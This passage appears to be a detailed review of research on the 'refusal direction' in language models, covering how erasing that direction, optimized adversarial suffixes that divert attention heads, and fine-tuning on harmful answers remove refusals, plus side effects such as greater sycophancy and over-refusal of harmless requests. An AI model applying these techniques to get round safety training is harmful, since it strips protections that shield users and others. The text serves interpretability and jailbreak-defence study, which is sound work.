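| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

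On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, none of the 15 scores in the table moved by more than 1.5 points, and 7 rose. Across all 13 models and every test except TruthfulQA, the average drop was below 1%.

Some of the larger changes, such as Qwen 7B's gain of 3.2 points on TinyHellaSwag and Llama 3 8B's loss of 2.5, are probably noise. TinyHellaSwag is a sample of 400 questions from a bigger test, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points.

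Two models did get worse. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and from 56.8 to 54.8 on MMLU. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. The paper reports all four drops as statistically significant, using 99% confidence intervals. Testing 13 models on five benchmarks gives 65 comparisons, and chance alone should put fewer than one of them outside such an interval, so at least some of these drops are real.

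The researchers limited KL divergence to 0.1 when choosing a direction, but this check did not predict which models would do worse on these five tests. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, which did worse, both scored 0.069. Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B came closer to the limit, at 0.091 and 0.092, and showed no loss distinguishable from noise.

### Why did TruthfulQA fall?

On TruthfulQA, unlike the other tests, all 13 models did worse, by between 1.0 points (Llama 2 70B) and 5.9 (Yi 6B). If the change had no effect on this test and scores rose or fell at random, all 13 would drop about once in 8,000 tries.

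Within every family, larger models lost less. In the Qwen family, for example, the losses were 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points, from smallest model to largest. The paper's main text gives figures only for the largest model in each family, where the loss was smallest, though it describes the drop as consistent. The other figures are in an appendix.

The researchers' explanation is that TruthfulQA includes categories close to the topics models refuse, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They give the example of a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise. The changed version called it "the eternal question" and offered reasons why a government might hide the truth, such as national security and fear of panic.

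The researchers cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who removed models' safety training by fine-tuning and also saw TruthfulQA scores fall. Fine-tuning has little in common with removing the refusal direction, so the scores may fall whenever safety training is removed, whatever the method.

The paper doesn't break the scores down by category, which would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the changed models should do worse on conspiracies and stereotypes and about as well as before on topics like nutrition or proverbs. The UFO example is also a written answer, whereas the leaderboard's version of the test involves no writing. Its score is the share of probability that the model puts on the true answers in a fixed list. The fall therefore means that the changed models put a somewhat larger share of probability on common falsehoods, which is different from being willing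 to discuss them.

A later experiment suggests that the explanation accounts for at most part of the loss. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, erased difference-in-means directions from seven models, six of them newer than any in the original study, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then used gradients to search for a direction that removes refusal without changing the answers to harmless instructions. Erasing that direction got past refusals about as often, but the loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. If removing refusal caused the whole loss, a better direction could not have reduced it, so some of the loss evidently came from whatever else the difference in means had captured. The remaining 60% could still have the cause that Arditi's group described.

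(The pattern by size did not carry over to the newer models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost 7.4 points and the 1.5-billion one lost 3.6.)

Even if the explanation is entirely right about where the loss comes from, it doesn't make the loss harmless. A user who asks about UFOs would probably prefer the model that corrects the premise.

### Loss on ordinary text

The other measurement Arditi had promised was cross-entropy loss, which shows how well a model predicts a text that already exists. At each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, the loss over n tokens is

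L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0. Perplexity, which a forum reader had measured in April, is e raised to the power of the loss, L.

The researchers used three kinds of text because each had a flaw. The first was The Pile, a large collection that they describe as scraped web text. Some chat models behave badly on text without a chat format, so the researchers added Alpaca's instructions and answers in each model's own format and counted only the answers. But some models, Gemma 7B most of all, are poor at predicting answers they didn't generate, so the third text was each unchanged model's own answers to 100 Alpaca instructions.

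They compared erasing the direction with subtracting the difference in means at one layer. For Llama 3 8B they also tried fine-tuning on harmful answers. These are that model's losses:

| Llama 3 8B | The Pile | Alpaca answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Direction erased | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Vector subtracted | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

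The last column is the most sensitive. A loss of 0.195 means that the model typically gave its own next token a probability of about 82%. The probability was 81% after erasure and 64% after subtraction.

That column measures how far a changed model has moved from the original. It doesn't measure quality, because the unchanged model wrote the text by always choosing its most probable token, so almost any change to the model will raise the loss, even an improvement. Erasure changed the loss a little in all 13 models. The largest change was in Yi 34B, from 0.191 to 0.259, which fits that model's lower benchmark scores. Subtraction at least roughly doubled the loss in every model and nearly quadrupled it in Llama 2 7B.

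Both interventions removed refusal about equally well. In Llama 3 8B, each cut the share of refusals from 95% to 1%. These figures, which were missing from Arditi's argument with Zou, show that subtraction gets past refusals but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

The damage from subtraction occurs on harmless prompts. As in the toy model, subtraction shifts their activations as far as those of harmful prompts, pushing them outside the usual range, while erasure barely moves them.

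Two things weaken the comparison. The researchers subtracted the vector only at its natural size, and a smaller multiple might have done less harm while still stopping most refusals. The Alpaca results are also mixed, with four of the five Llama models having a lower loss after subtraction than after erasure.

Fine-tuning removed refusal slightly better than either method and moved the model further from its original answers than erasure did. The fine-tuned model's loss on Alpaca was well below the unchanged model's. The researchers suspect this is because the harmful answers used for fine-tuning came from another chat model, whose style resembles Alpaca's. If so, the lower loss can reflect a change of style with no gain in ability.

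### Talking to a changed model

The paper's appendix also has some informal checks, all on Llama 3 8B. The first tested whether the change merely stops the model from producing its stock refusal phrases. The researchers asked the changed model to say that it could not provide instructions for making a bomb, and it repeated the sentence. This one prompt is enough to show that the model could still produce those words.

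On a random sample of harmless Alpaca instructions, the two versions gave nearly the same answers, and often identical ones. Both chose the same eyewear company as an example of a successful small business, and their summaries differed mainly in the last few figures.

The researchers listed five requests, two harmless and three objectionable, and asked which ones the model should accept. The changed model sorted them exactly as the original had, but its reasons for refusing no longer made sense. The original gave reasons one would expect, such as the danger of explaining how to make a firebomb, whereas the changed model rejected that request because it was factual and not "a request for a creative response". The researchers wrote that the model "may have trouble understanding its new refusal behavior".

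The researchers also take these experiments as preliminary evidence that the chat personality stays the same. I would not rely on that, because in the appendix the changed model began its answer to the sorting question by calling it a delightful set of queries, and the original model did not.

### Later measurements

The researchers considered every measure of coherence flawed, so they used several. This helps if the flaws are different, but the benchmarks and the losses share one, because neither measures how a model behaves toward the person it is talking to.

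Later tests of knowledge and reasoning have found much the same as Arditi's group. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased difference-in-means directions from their seven models, no score on MMLU, ARC or GSM8K fell by more than 2.6 points. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) covers six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and includes erasing a random direction as a control. Erasing the refusal direction changed the score on 1,000 MMLU questions by less than a point in five models. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 74.7 to 72.6, while erasing the random direction gave 74.8. A drop of that size on 1,000 questions could still be chance.

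Removing refusal had clearer side effects in tests of behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) removed refusal from three small models and measured the effect on 18 datasets, most of them unrelated to school subjects. The models' reasoning held up, but they became more sycophantic (agreeing uncritically with the user) and more inclined to prolong a conversation for no good reason. Llama 3.1 8B got much worse at moral common sense and at rejecting toxic statements about social groups, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed on either. Siu and colleagues note that earlier studies had looked for such side effects mainly with TruthfulQA.

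The UFO answer goes along with a false premise, as a sycophantic model would, so the drop in TruthfulQA scores may have been an early sign of a broader change in manner. This is a conjecture, as neither study tested the connection.

Siu and colleagues also tried choosing directions without the KL divergence check. This often more than doubled the side effects, so the check is useful even though it did not single out Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

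Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, lost the most ability. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers erased a refusal direction from four such models and tested them on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. The models did worse in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original score. The researchers had taken this direction from the chain of thought, and it had little in common with the one at the end of the prompt, so the result does not contradict the 2024 measurements. Erasing a direction found in the middle of a model's reasoning may also remove more of the reasoning.

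## What did the paper find out about adversarial suffixes?

In one small model, Arditi and his colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a string added to a request to stop the model from refusing, lowered activation along the refusal direction to the level of harmless requests. The suffix apparently did this by drawing the model's attention away from the request itself. Later studies of other models largely support these findings and help explain why Zou's group had found that a model still represents harmfulness under the same kind of attack.

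### Why would gibberish work?

Most jailbreaks are intelligible, such as a user's claim to be writing a novel or to have a good reason for asking. An adversarial suffix usually means nothing to a human reader, gives no reason for the request, and leaves the request's wording unchanged. Yet *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes such strings as consistently getting past the safeguards of open models and of GPT-4.

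The suffix might stop the model from recognizing that the request is harmful, or the model might recognize the harm and still not refuse. The model's answers don't show which explanation is right, because it complies in both cases. The refusal direction gave researchers something to measure inside the model before the answer begins. They already knew that erasing the direction makes a model comply, so they could check whether a suffix in the prompt suppresses the direction in a similar way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports the results.

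### One model and one suffix

The researchers tested Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models, with a single suffix that Syed had found worked on it across many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings were a control, since any added text lengthens the prompt and separates the request from the answer. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

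In each run they recorded the activation a at the last token of the prompt and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction:

cos(a, r̂) = r̂ᵀa / |a|

The top of the fraction is the projection, and dividing it by the activation's length, |a|, gives a number between −1 and 1. In the toy model, the harmful average (5, 2) has a similarity of 5/√29, or about 0.93, and the harmless average (1, 2) has one of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

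The similarity was very high for harmful requests and stayed high when the researchers added random strings. With the suffix, it fell steeply to about the level of the harmless requests, so the fall came from this particular string rather than from added text in general.

A cosine can fall for two reasons, however. Suppose a suffix moved the toy activation from (5, 2) to (5, 12). The similarity would drop to 5/13, or about 0.38, although the activation still lies 5 units along the direction. The refusal signal would be as large as before but mixed with a lot of other material. (That might weaken refusal too, because layers rescale the stream before they read it.)

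Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, separated the two effects. They studied four open models, with 10,000 suffixes for each, and measured how far a suffix pushes an activation back along the refusal direction:

push = r̂ᵀa(request) − r̂ᵀa(request with suffix)

They also measured the orthogonal shift, the size of the change at right angles to the direction. In the toy example, moving from (5, 2) to (5, 12) gives a push of 0 and an orthogonal shift of 10. Moving from (5, 2) to (1, 2) instead gives a push of 4 and no orthogonal shift.

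Ball and colleagues studied why some suffixes also work on requests they were not made for. The successful ones mainly pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Shifts orthogonal to that direction mattered less, to a degree that varied between models. Requests that lay less far along the refusal direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success, which is consistent with suffixes acting on refusal in general, largely regardless of the request's topic.

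### Eight attention heads

The suffix can affect the last token only through attention heads, since nothing else moves information between tokens. At each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then writes a mixture of the information at those tokens in proportion to the weights.

To find the heads that matter for refusal, the researchers used direct feature attribution. The residual stream is a sum, so its projection on the refusal direction is the sum of the projections of its parts:

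r̂ᵀx = r̂ᵀx₀ + r̂ᵀo₁ + r̂ᵀo₂ + …

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector and each o is the output of one component. Each term is that component's direct contribution to the refusal signal. If one head writes 3 units along the direction, another writes 2 and everything else adds 1, the total is 6 and the first head supplies half of it. The method misses indirect influence, as when a component writes nothing along the direction but causes a later component to write along it.

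The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct contributions on harmful requests. Adding the suffix cut these contributions sharply, while random strings had no comparable effect. The heads normally attended mostly to the request, but with the suffix in place, much of that attention moved to the suffix.

In an example with invented numbers, a head gives the request a weight of 0.7. The request's tokens would supply 10 units along the refusal direction at full weight, and all other tokens supply none, so the head writes 7 units. If a suffix draws away 0.6 of that weight, leaving 0.1, the head writes 1 unit, although the request has not changed.

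This would explain much of how a suffix can work without meaning anything to a person. It can attract attention weight from the right heads while giving them little refusal signal. The results for the heads also partly address the concern about the cosine, since the amount they wrote along the refusal direction did fall.

The evidence is only observational, because the researchers measured attention but did not move it back to the request to see whether the model would refuse again. Disabling six heads did not end refusals in the 2023 project, so a drop in a few heads may not determine whether the model refuses. Here, the whole activation's similarity to the refusal direction also fell, which suggests that other components did not make up for the loss.

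The paper acknowledges that its analysis does not fully explain how suffixes work. The eight heads were chosen for their role in harmful requests without a suffix, so the analysis would miss a component that becomes important only when a suffix is present.

### More suffixes and a causal test

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran a causal test a year later in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. They repeated their key evaluations on a Qwen and a Llama model, with 100 suffixes each.

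The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text only occasionally made an attack fail. The first block still defeated most attacks when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening word for the model's answer, which suggests that suffixes do more than make the model open that way.

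For the reverse test, they paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and in most cases the failed attack then succeeded. The route from the suffix to the template tokens was therefore necessary for these attacks and mostly sufficient. Arditi's group had applied the same two tests to the refusal direction, and these results fill the gap in their suffix experiment, at least for Gemma.

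Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last token. The optimized suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the output, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate the output more strongly. When the researchers damped this effect as a defence, attacks succeeded at most half as often, and the model lost little of its usefulness.

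These contributions include everything the heads write, only part of which lies along the refusal direction. The study therefore supports the part of the 2024 finding about attention more directly than the part about the refusal direction. The results of Ball and colleagues are better evidence for the latter.

Readable jailbreaks may involve a similar loss of attention. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the unsafe part of a request falls consistently across models and kinds of attack, including rewritten prompts and prompts that rely on examples. Two existing defences worked better the more they restored that attention.

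Optimized suffixes don't work on every model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found them ineffective on both models it studied, and used readable phrases about fiction or satire instead. Studies of successful suffixes can't show why suffixes fail on some models.

### Did the model still register the harm?

The 2024 result seemed to conflict with *Representation Engineering*, which built a harmfulness direction for Vicuna 13B from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. That direction stayed accurate under jailbreak text, even with an adversarial suffix that cut the model's refusals of harmful requests to 16%. Arditi's group ran no experiment to explain the difference.

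The two groups' different measures explain little of the conflict. A classifier can stay accurate while harmful requests move toward the dividing line, as long as they don't cross it. But in Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests with the suffix ended up about where the harmless ones were, so a classifier that used the refusal direction would have failed.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer a better explanation. They argue that models represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal mainly at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. All three of their models refused less often without those template tokens. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused 59% of harmful requests without them and 96% with them. This suggests that the model makes part of its decision to refuse only after reading the request.

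Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. Llama 3 8B, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for these requests grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused.

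The researchers then computed a difference in means at each place. The two directions were quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in two of the three models.

Another experiment compared the effects of the two directions. After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model would therefore use an agreeable word to say that a request was harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests tended to change the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

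This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm, because "No" also resembles the start of a refusal. The direction might make that word more likely whatever the model had concluded about the request.

For jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues scored how close a request's activations were to the averages for harmful and harmless requests:

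harmfulness score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ(harmful)) − cos(h, μ(harmless))]

Here h is the activation at the last token of the instruction. The refusal score is similar, but it compares the activation at the last token of the prompt with the averages for refused and accepted requests. With adversarial suffixes, the refusal score was generally negative, so the activations resembled those of accepted requests. The harmfulness score still stayed high in some cases.

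When the researchers used the harmfulness score as a detector, it classified 91% of the successful suffix attacks on Llama 3 8B as harmful, and all of those on the other two models. It caught only 42% to 75% of requests reworded to be persuasive. This suggests that some persuasive rewording makes a request appear less harmful to the model, while suffixes mostly do not.

On this account, the harmfulness that Zou's group measured could survive a suffix while the signal that Arditi's group measured at the end of the prompt collapsed. This is plausible because the architecture prevents a suffix from altering activations at the words of the request, which come before it. The suffix can change only how much information from those words reaches later tokens, and the attention experiments showed such a change.

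Differences between models are also a less likely explanation than they were in 2024, because Ball and colleagues linked successful suffixes to a push away from the refusal direction in four models, including Vicuna 13B. Still, Zhao and colleagues did not rerun either earlier experiment. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and describe their work as an existence proof that may not carry over to larger ones. Their account reconciles the two results well, but testing it directly would require measuring both directions in one model with the same suffixes.

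Work from 2026 has found similar separations between harmfulness and refusal in settings other than adversarial suffixes. *HARC* reports a separation in five model families and finds that the overlap between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B they are furthest apart in the late layers, and the paper proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this gap. *Minionese* found that models could often represent a request in a less well-resourced language as harmful without refusing it. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, which studies attacks spread over several messages, harmfulness stayed easier to read than refusal-related signals. It describes the two representations as only "partially distinct", which is more cautious than "separately" in the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper.

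## Is there only one direction, and does it represent refusal?

The title *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* can be read as claiming that changing a model's activations along one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off. The 2024 experiments support this reading, with exceptions such as Llama 2 under its default system prompt. The title can also suggest that no other direction would do this, or that the direction is how the model represents refusal. Arditi's group did not test whether the direction is the only one, and they declined to say what it represents.

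### Can two directions both be necessary and sufficient?

Arditi's group write that their direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but this doesn't imply that it is the only refusal direction.

Suppose a model's activations contain two independent signals, each averaging 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 5.5. It refuses a typical harmful request, where the sum is 10, and answers a typical harmless one, where the sum is 2. Erasing the first signal from a harmful request lowers the sum to 5, so the model complies. Adding 4, the difference between the averages, to the first signal on a harmless request raises the sum to 6, so the model refuses. The same holds for the second signal, so both are necessary and sufficient in the sense of the 2024 tests.

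The same thing can happen when one signal causes another. If a model computes that a request is harmful and later uses this to produce a second signal that leads to refusal, erasing either signal stops the refusal and adding either one can start it.

The method for choosing a direction also could not show whether there is only one. For each model, the researchers scored a large set of candidates and kept one. The chosen direction came from the last token of the prompt in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier token in the other four. The runners-up may have worked nearly as well, but the main tests used only the chosen directions. The paper accurately describes its result as an existence proof, which shows that there is at least one direction but not how many there are.

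In a trivial sense there are always many. Suppose that all of the refusal signal lies along r̂ and that someone erases a neighbouring direction u instead. The share of the signal that remains is

1 − cos²(u, r̂)

Removing a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a working refusal direction leaves only 19% of the component along the working direction, which may be too little to cause a refusal. Directions close to a working one will therefore usually work too. It matters more whether very different directions can also control refusal.

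### The principal-component plots

The April post argued that refusal occupies only one dimension. The researchers applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token for harmful and harmless prompts, at several layers. This method finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first component alone separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it was identical to the difference in means. The researchers called this "strong evidence" that the model represents refusal as a one-dimensional subspace, meaning a single line in the space of activations.

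The match with the difference in means is less informative than it looks. When two sets of equal size are pooled, their total spread is

S = W + ¼ ddᵀ

where W is the average spread within the two sets and d is the difference between their means. If the means are far enough apart, the last term dominates, and the first component has to lie close to d.

In the earlier toy model, the means are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so d is (4, 0) and the last term adds 4 to the variance of the horizontal number. If each set also has a variance of 1 in both numbers, the total variance is 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the first component is the refusal direction. If the topic of the request gave the vertical number a variance of 9, the first component would be vertical instead.

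So the plots show that, in those layers, whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts is the largest source of variation at the last token. But any two sets of prompts that differ enough, such as cooking questions and legal questions, would produce the same pattern.

Points along a single line in the plot can also reflect two features. Suppose every harmful request raises a harm signal by 4 and a separate refusal signal by 3, while harmless requests leave both at 0. Every point is then at (0, 0) or (4, 3), and the analysis finds only one component, (0.8, 0.6), although the model represents two quantities. Separating them requires prompts on which they differ. Zhao and colleagues later used harmful requests that the model answers.

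Principal components rank directions by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much the directions affect the model's behaviour. A direction with little variation could still strongly affect later layers, but it would be missing from the plot.

One forum reader asked whether the match meant that the model was focused entirely on refusing from about layer 15 onwards. The plots can't show this, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written. A large difference between the two sets would remain even if the later layers did nothing further about refusal.

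The October version of the paper has no principal component analysis in its text. Its abstract still refers to a "one-dimensional subspace", but now says that the subspace mediates refusal, and the evidence for this comes from erasing and adding the direction. Dropping the principal component plots made the argument stronger, because they were its weakest support and the post's boldest conclusion rested on them.

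### Harm, danger or refusal?

In the April post, Arditi's group left open whether the direction represents "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. One reader noticed that the models in the post's examples kept calling harmless requests unethical, and asked whether the direction was an "ethics scale" or a threshold for refusing.

In other examples from the paper, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list verbs in the present continuous because it would be "illegal and unethical", and refused to write an essay in favour of a lower voting age on the grounds that voting should not be promoted. If the direction encoded only a decision to decline, one might expect the model to give a wider range of reasons, such as not knowing the answer. The examples therefore slightly favour the view that the direction represents harm. But safety training pairs refusals with these reasons, so a pure refusal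 signal could produce the same words.

Another reader suggested discussing harm and danger with a model that can't represent the direction. The paper's closest experiment is some evidence against the direction representing harm. Llama 3 8B, modified this way, still sorted acceptable requests from objectionable ones as the original model had, which should have been difficult if the direction had been its only representation of harm. But this was a single question to one model, and the reasons in its answer were muddled.

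### Was the direction there before chat training?

A forum reader asked in April whether refusal is a new concept in chat models, or whether base models learn something like harmfulness that later training turns into refusal. One of the authors replied that preliminary results supported the second explanation, and promised to check more carefully for the paper.

In an appendix, the researchers ran four chat models and the base models they were built from on samples of harmful and harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at a line break after the instruction and measured their cosine similarity with the refusal direction from the corresponding chat model. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. The researchers concluded that safety training repurposes an existing direction rather than creating a new one.

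In this comparison, the researchers only observed activations and did not erase or add the direction in a base model. The test therefore shows that the direction distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions there, but not that the base model uses it for anything. The two sets of instructions also came from different collections, as in the main experiments, and a base model's activations would reflect any difference in style between them.

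Arditi's group state in the same appendix that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". If that is right, the direction can't represent refusal in a base model. It would have to represent something else, most likely harmfulness, which safety training then connects to refusing.

The premise is doubtful. According to the related-work section of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Kissane, Nanda and two others found in a September 2024 forum post, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, that base models already refuse a good deal and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. Nanda had supervised the refusal project, and the October version of its paper still contains the sentence about base models.

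The two accounts may differ partly over how often a base model must refuse before it counts. The same related-work section calls refusal in base models "substantial", while the paper's list of limitations cites the same forum post for the claim that it is "much weaker" without chat training. The form of the prompt could also matter. Arditi's group note that a base model given a question is likely to continue with another question. A prompt that looks like a conversation with an assistant might draw out more refusals, since base models learn from text in which people and chatbots sometimes refuse.

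If base models do refuse, the test on four models can't distinguish harm from refusal, because a direction found in a base model could represent either. The finding that the direction exists before chat training still holds, and the transfer of directions between chat and base models supports it. The April post's explanation for the failed circuit search would be partly wrong, because it assumed that refusal develops only during fine-tuning. But the post also suggested that fine-tuning mostly refines what a model already has, which fits the evidence from base models.

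### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the refusal direction is unique. Their gradient search, which also produced the direction that lowered TruthfulQA scores less, found several independent directions that can each mediate refusal.

They also found whole families of such directions, which they called "concept cones". A cone is the set of all directions one can make by mixing a few basic directions v₁ to vₖ with weights that are not negative:

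C = {λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ : λᵢ ≥ 0}

The example with two signals shows why the family can have this shape. Mixing the two signals equally gives the direction (1, 1)/√2. Erasing it from a typical harmful request at (5, 5) leaves (0, 0), and the model complies. Adding it with a length of 4 to a harmless request at (1, 1) gives about (3.8, 3.8), and the model refuses. Every other mixture with non-negative weights also has both effects. The direction (1, −1)/√2, which has a negative weight, has neither effect. Erasing it leaves the harmful request at (5, 5), and adding it raises one signal by as much as it lowers the other, so the sum doesn't change. The directions that work therefore fill a wedge of the plane.

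Showing that two directions are independent is harder than showing that they are at right angles. An early layer might write a direction that causes a later layer to write a second one at right angles to it. Erasing the first would then remove both, because they would be steps in a single mechanism. This would still be a discovery about how the model refuses, but a different one from finding separate mechanisms.

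The cones contradict the idea that each model has only one direction that controls refusal, so "the refusal direction" is a misleading name for the direction a particular method finds. But any single direction in a cone is enough to control refusal, which is consistent with what Arditi's group showed for their direction.

If many directions pass the same tests, passing them is poor evidence that a direction corresponds to a concept the model uses. The difference in means might be a mixture of several meaningful directions, or lie between them without matching any.

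### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 2024 tests covered only harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, compares 11 categories taken from four public benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Two cover requests that a model can't carry out or that treat it as a person, and two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

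The researchers worked with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for the categories about missing information or ability.

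The directions for the different categories partly overlap. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is large, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Some of the overlap comes from the method, because most of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts and so had nearly the same average subtracted from them.

The researchers then added each direction to the activations on 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unchanged model refused exactly half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. On Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Most directions did the same on the other two models. The researchers concluded that all the directions work like one control knob, which makes the model refuse more prompts of both kinds.

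The direction for incomplete requests was an exception. It raised the rates on Llama only to 65% and 70%, and on Qwen it left them at 50% and 47%, so it had no real effect on how often Qwen refused. Directions will also look alike once nearly every answer is a refusal, even if they differ at lower strengths. The researchers tested lower strengths too and found the same broad trade-off, though the directions for non-safety categories approached near-total refusal somewhat more slowly.

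The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human. The direction from incomplete requests made it express confusion curtly, and the safety directions made it warn about harm and illegality. This bears on the reader's question about the "ethics scale", because the 2024 direction came from harmful requests and the refusals it induced cite harm, so it probably represents a reason for refusing as well as the refusal. In Gemma, the general safety direction was the most similar to a direction made by the 2024 method.

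Erasing the directions gave a less uniform picture. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model had refused and stopped refusing once the researchers erased a direction:

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
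| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most directions computed from a single category had little effect, but one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped most refusals in every model. This supports the 2024 claim about control and extends it to many kinds of refusal.

A simple model can account for both the steering and the erasure results. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a part that all categories share and a part of its own. Suppose also that each part has length 1 and that the shared part and all the categories' own parts are at right angles to one another. Any two categories' directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range the researchers found. Adding any category's direction pushes the chat model's activations along the shared part, so every category's direction induces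 refusal.

Erasing one category's direction leaves half of the shared signal (1 − 0.5), by the formula for neighbouring directions. Averaging the directions over 11 categories largely cancels their separate parts and raises the squared cosine with the shared part to 11/12, so erasing the average leaves only about 8% of the shared signal. The real directions form clusters, so their separate parts would cancel less completely. Still, this model may explain why the 2024 direction worked as well as it did. Arditi's group averaged over harmful requests from several collections, which would have had a similar effect across kinds of harm.

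The researchers also write that erasing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of safety-related requests, while refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% remained for the four categories that involve missing information or ability. This is hard to reconcile with the table's small numbers for general safety, unless the shared pool of test requests contained few safety-related ones or the two tests differed in some other way. The remaining refusals suggest that a direction taken from safety requests misses part of what produces other refusals.

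To find out why such different directions act alike, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active more often on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered, and scored each feature by

Δ = f(refused harmful) − f(answered harmless)

where f is the share of prompts on which the feature is active. A small group of high-scoring features recurred across categories, alongside many that belonged to only one or a few of them. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features also increased refusals, whereas random features had much weaker effects.

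The control was sometimes uneven. On Llama, the features for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of the prompts it should have answered but only 59% of those it should have refused. The features' meanings were also uncertain. The language model that the researchers used to label them described some features as being about harm in one benchmark and about a lack of ability in another. These features might represent something more general, such as a reason not to answer, or the labels might just reflect the prompts that the labelling model saw.

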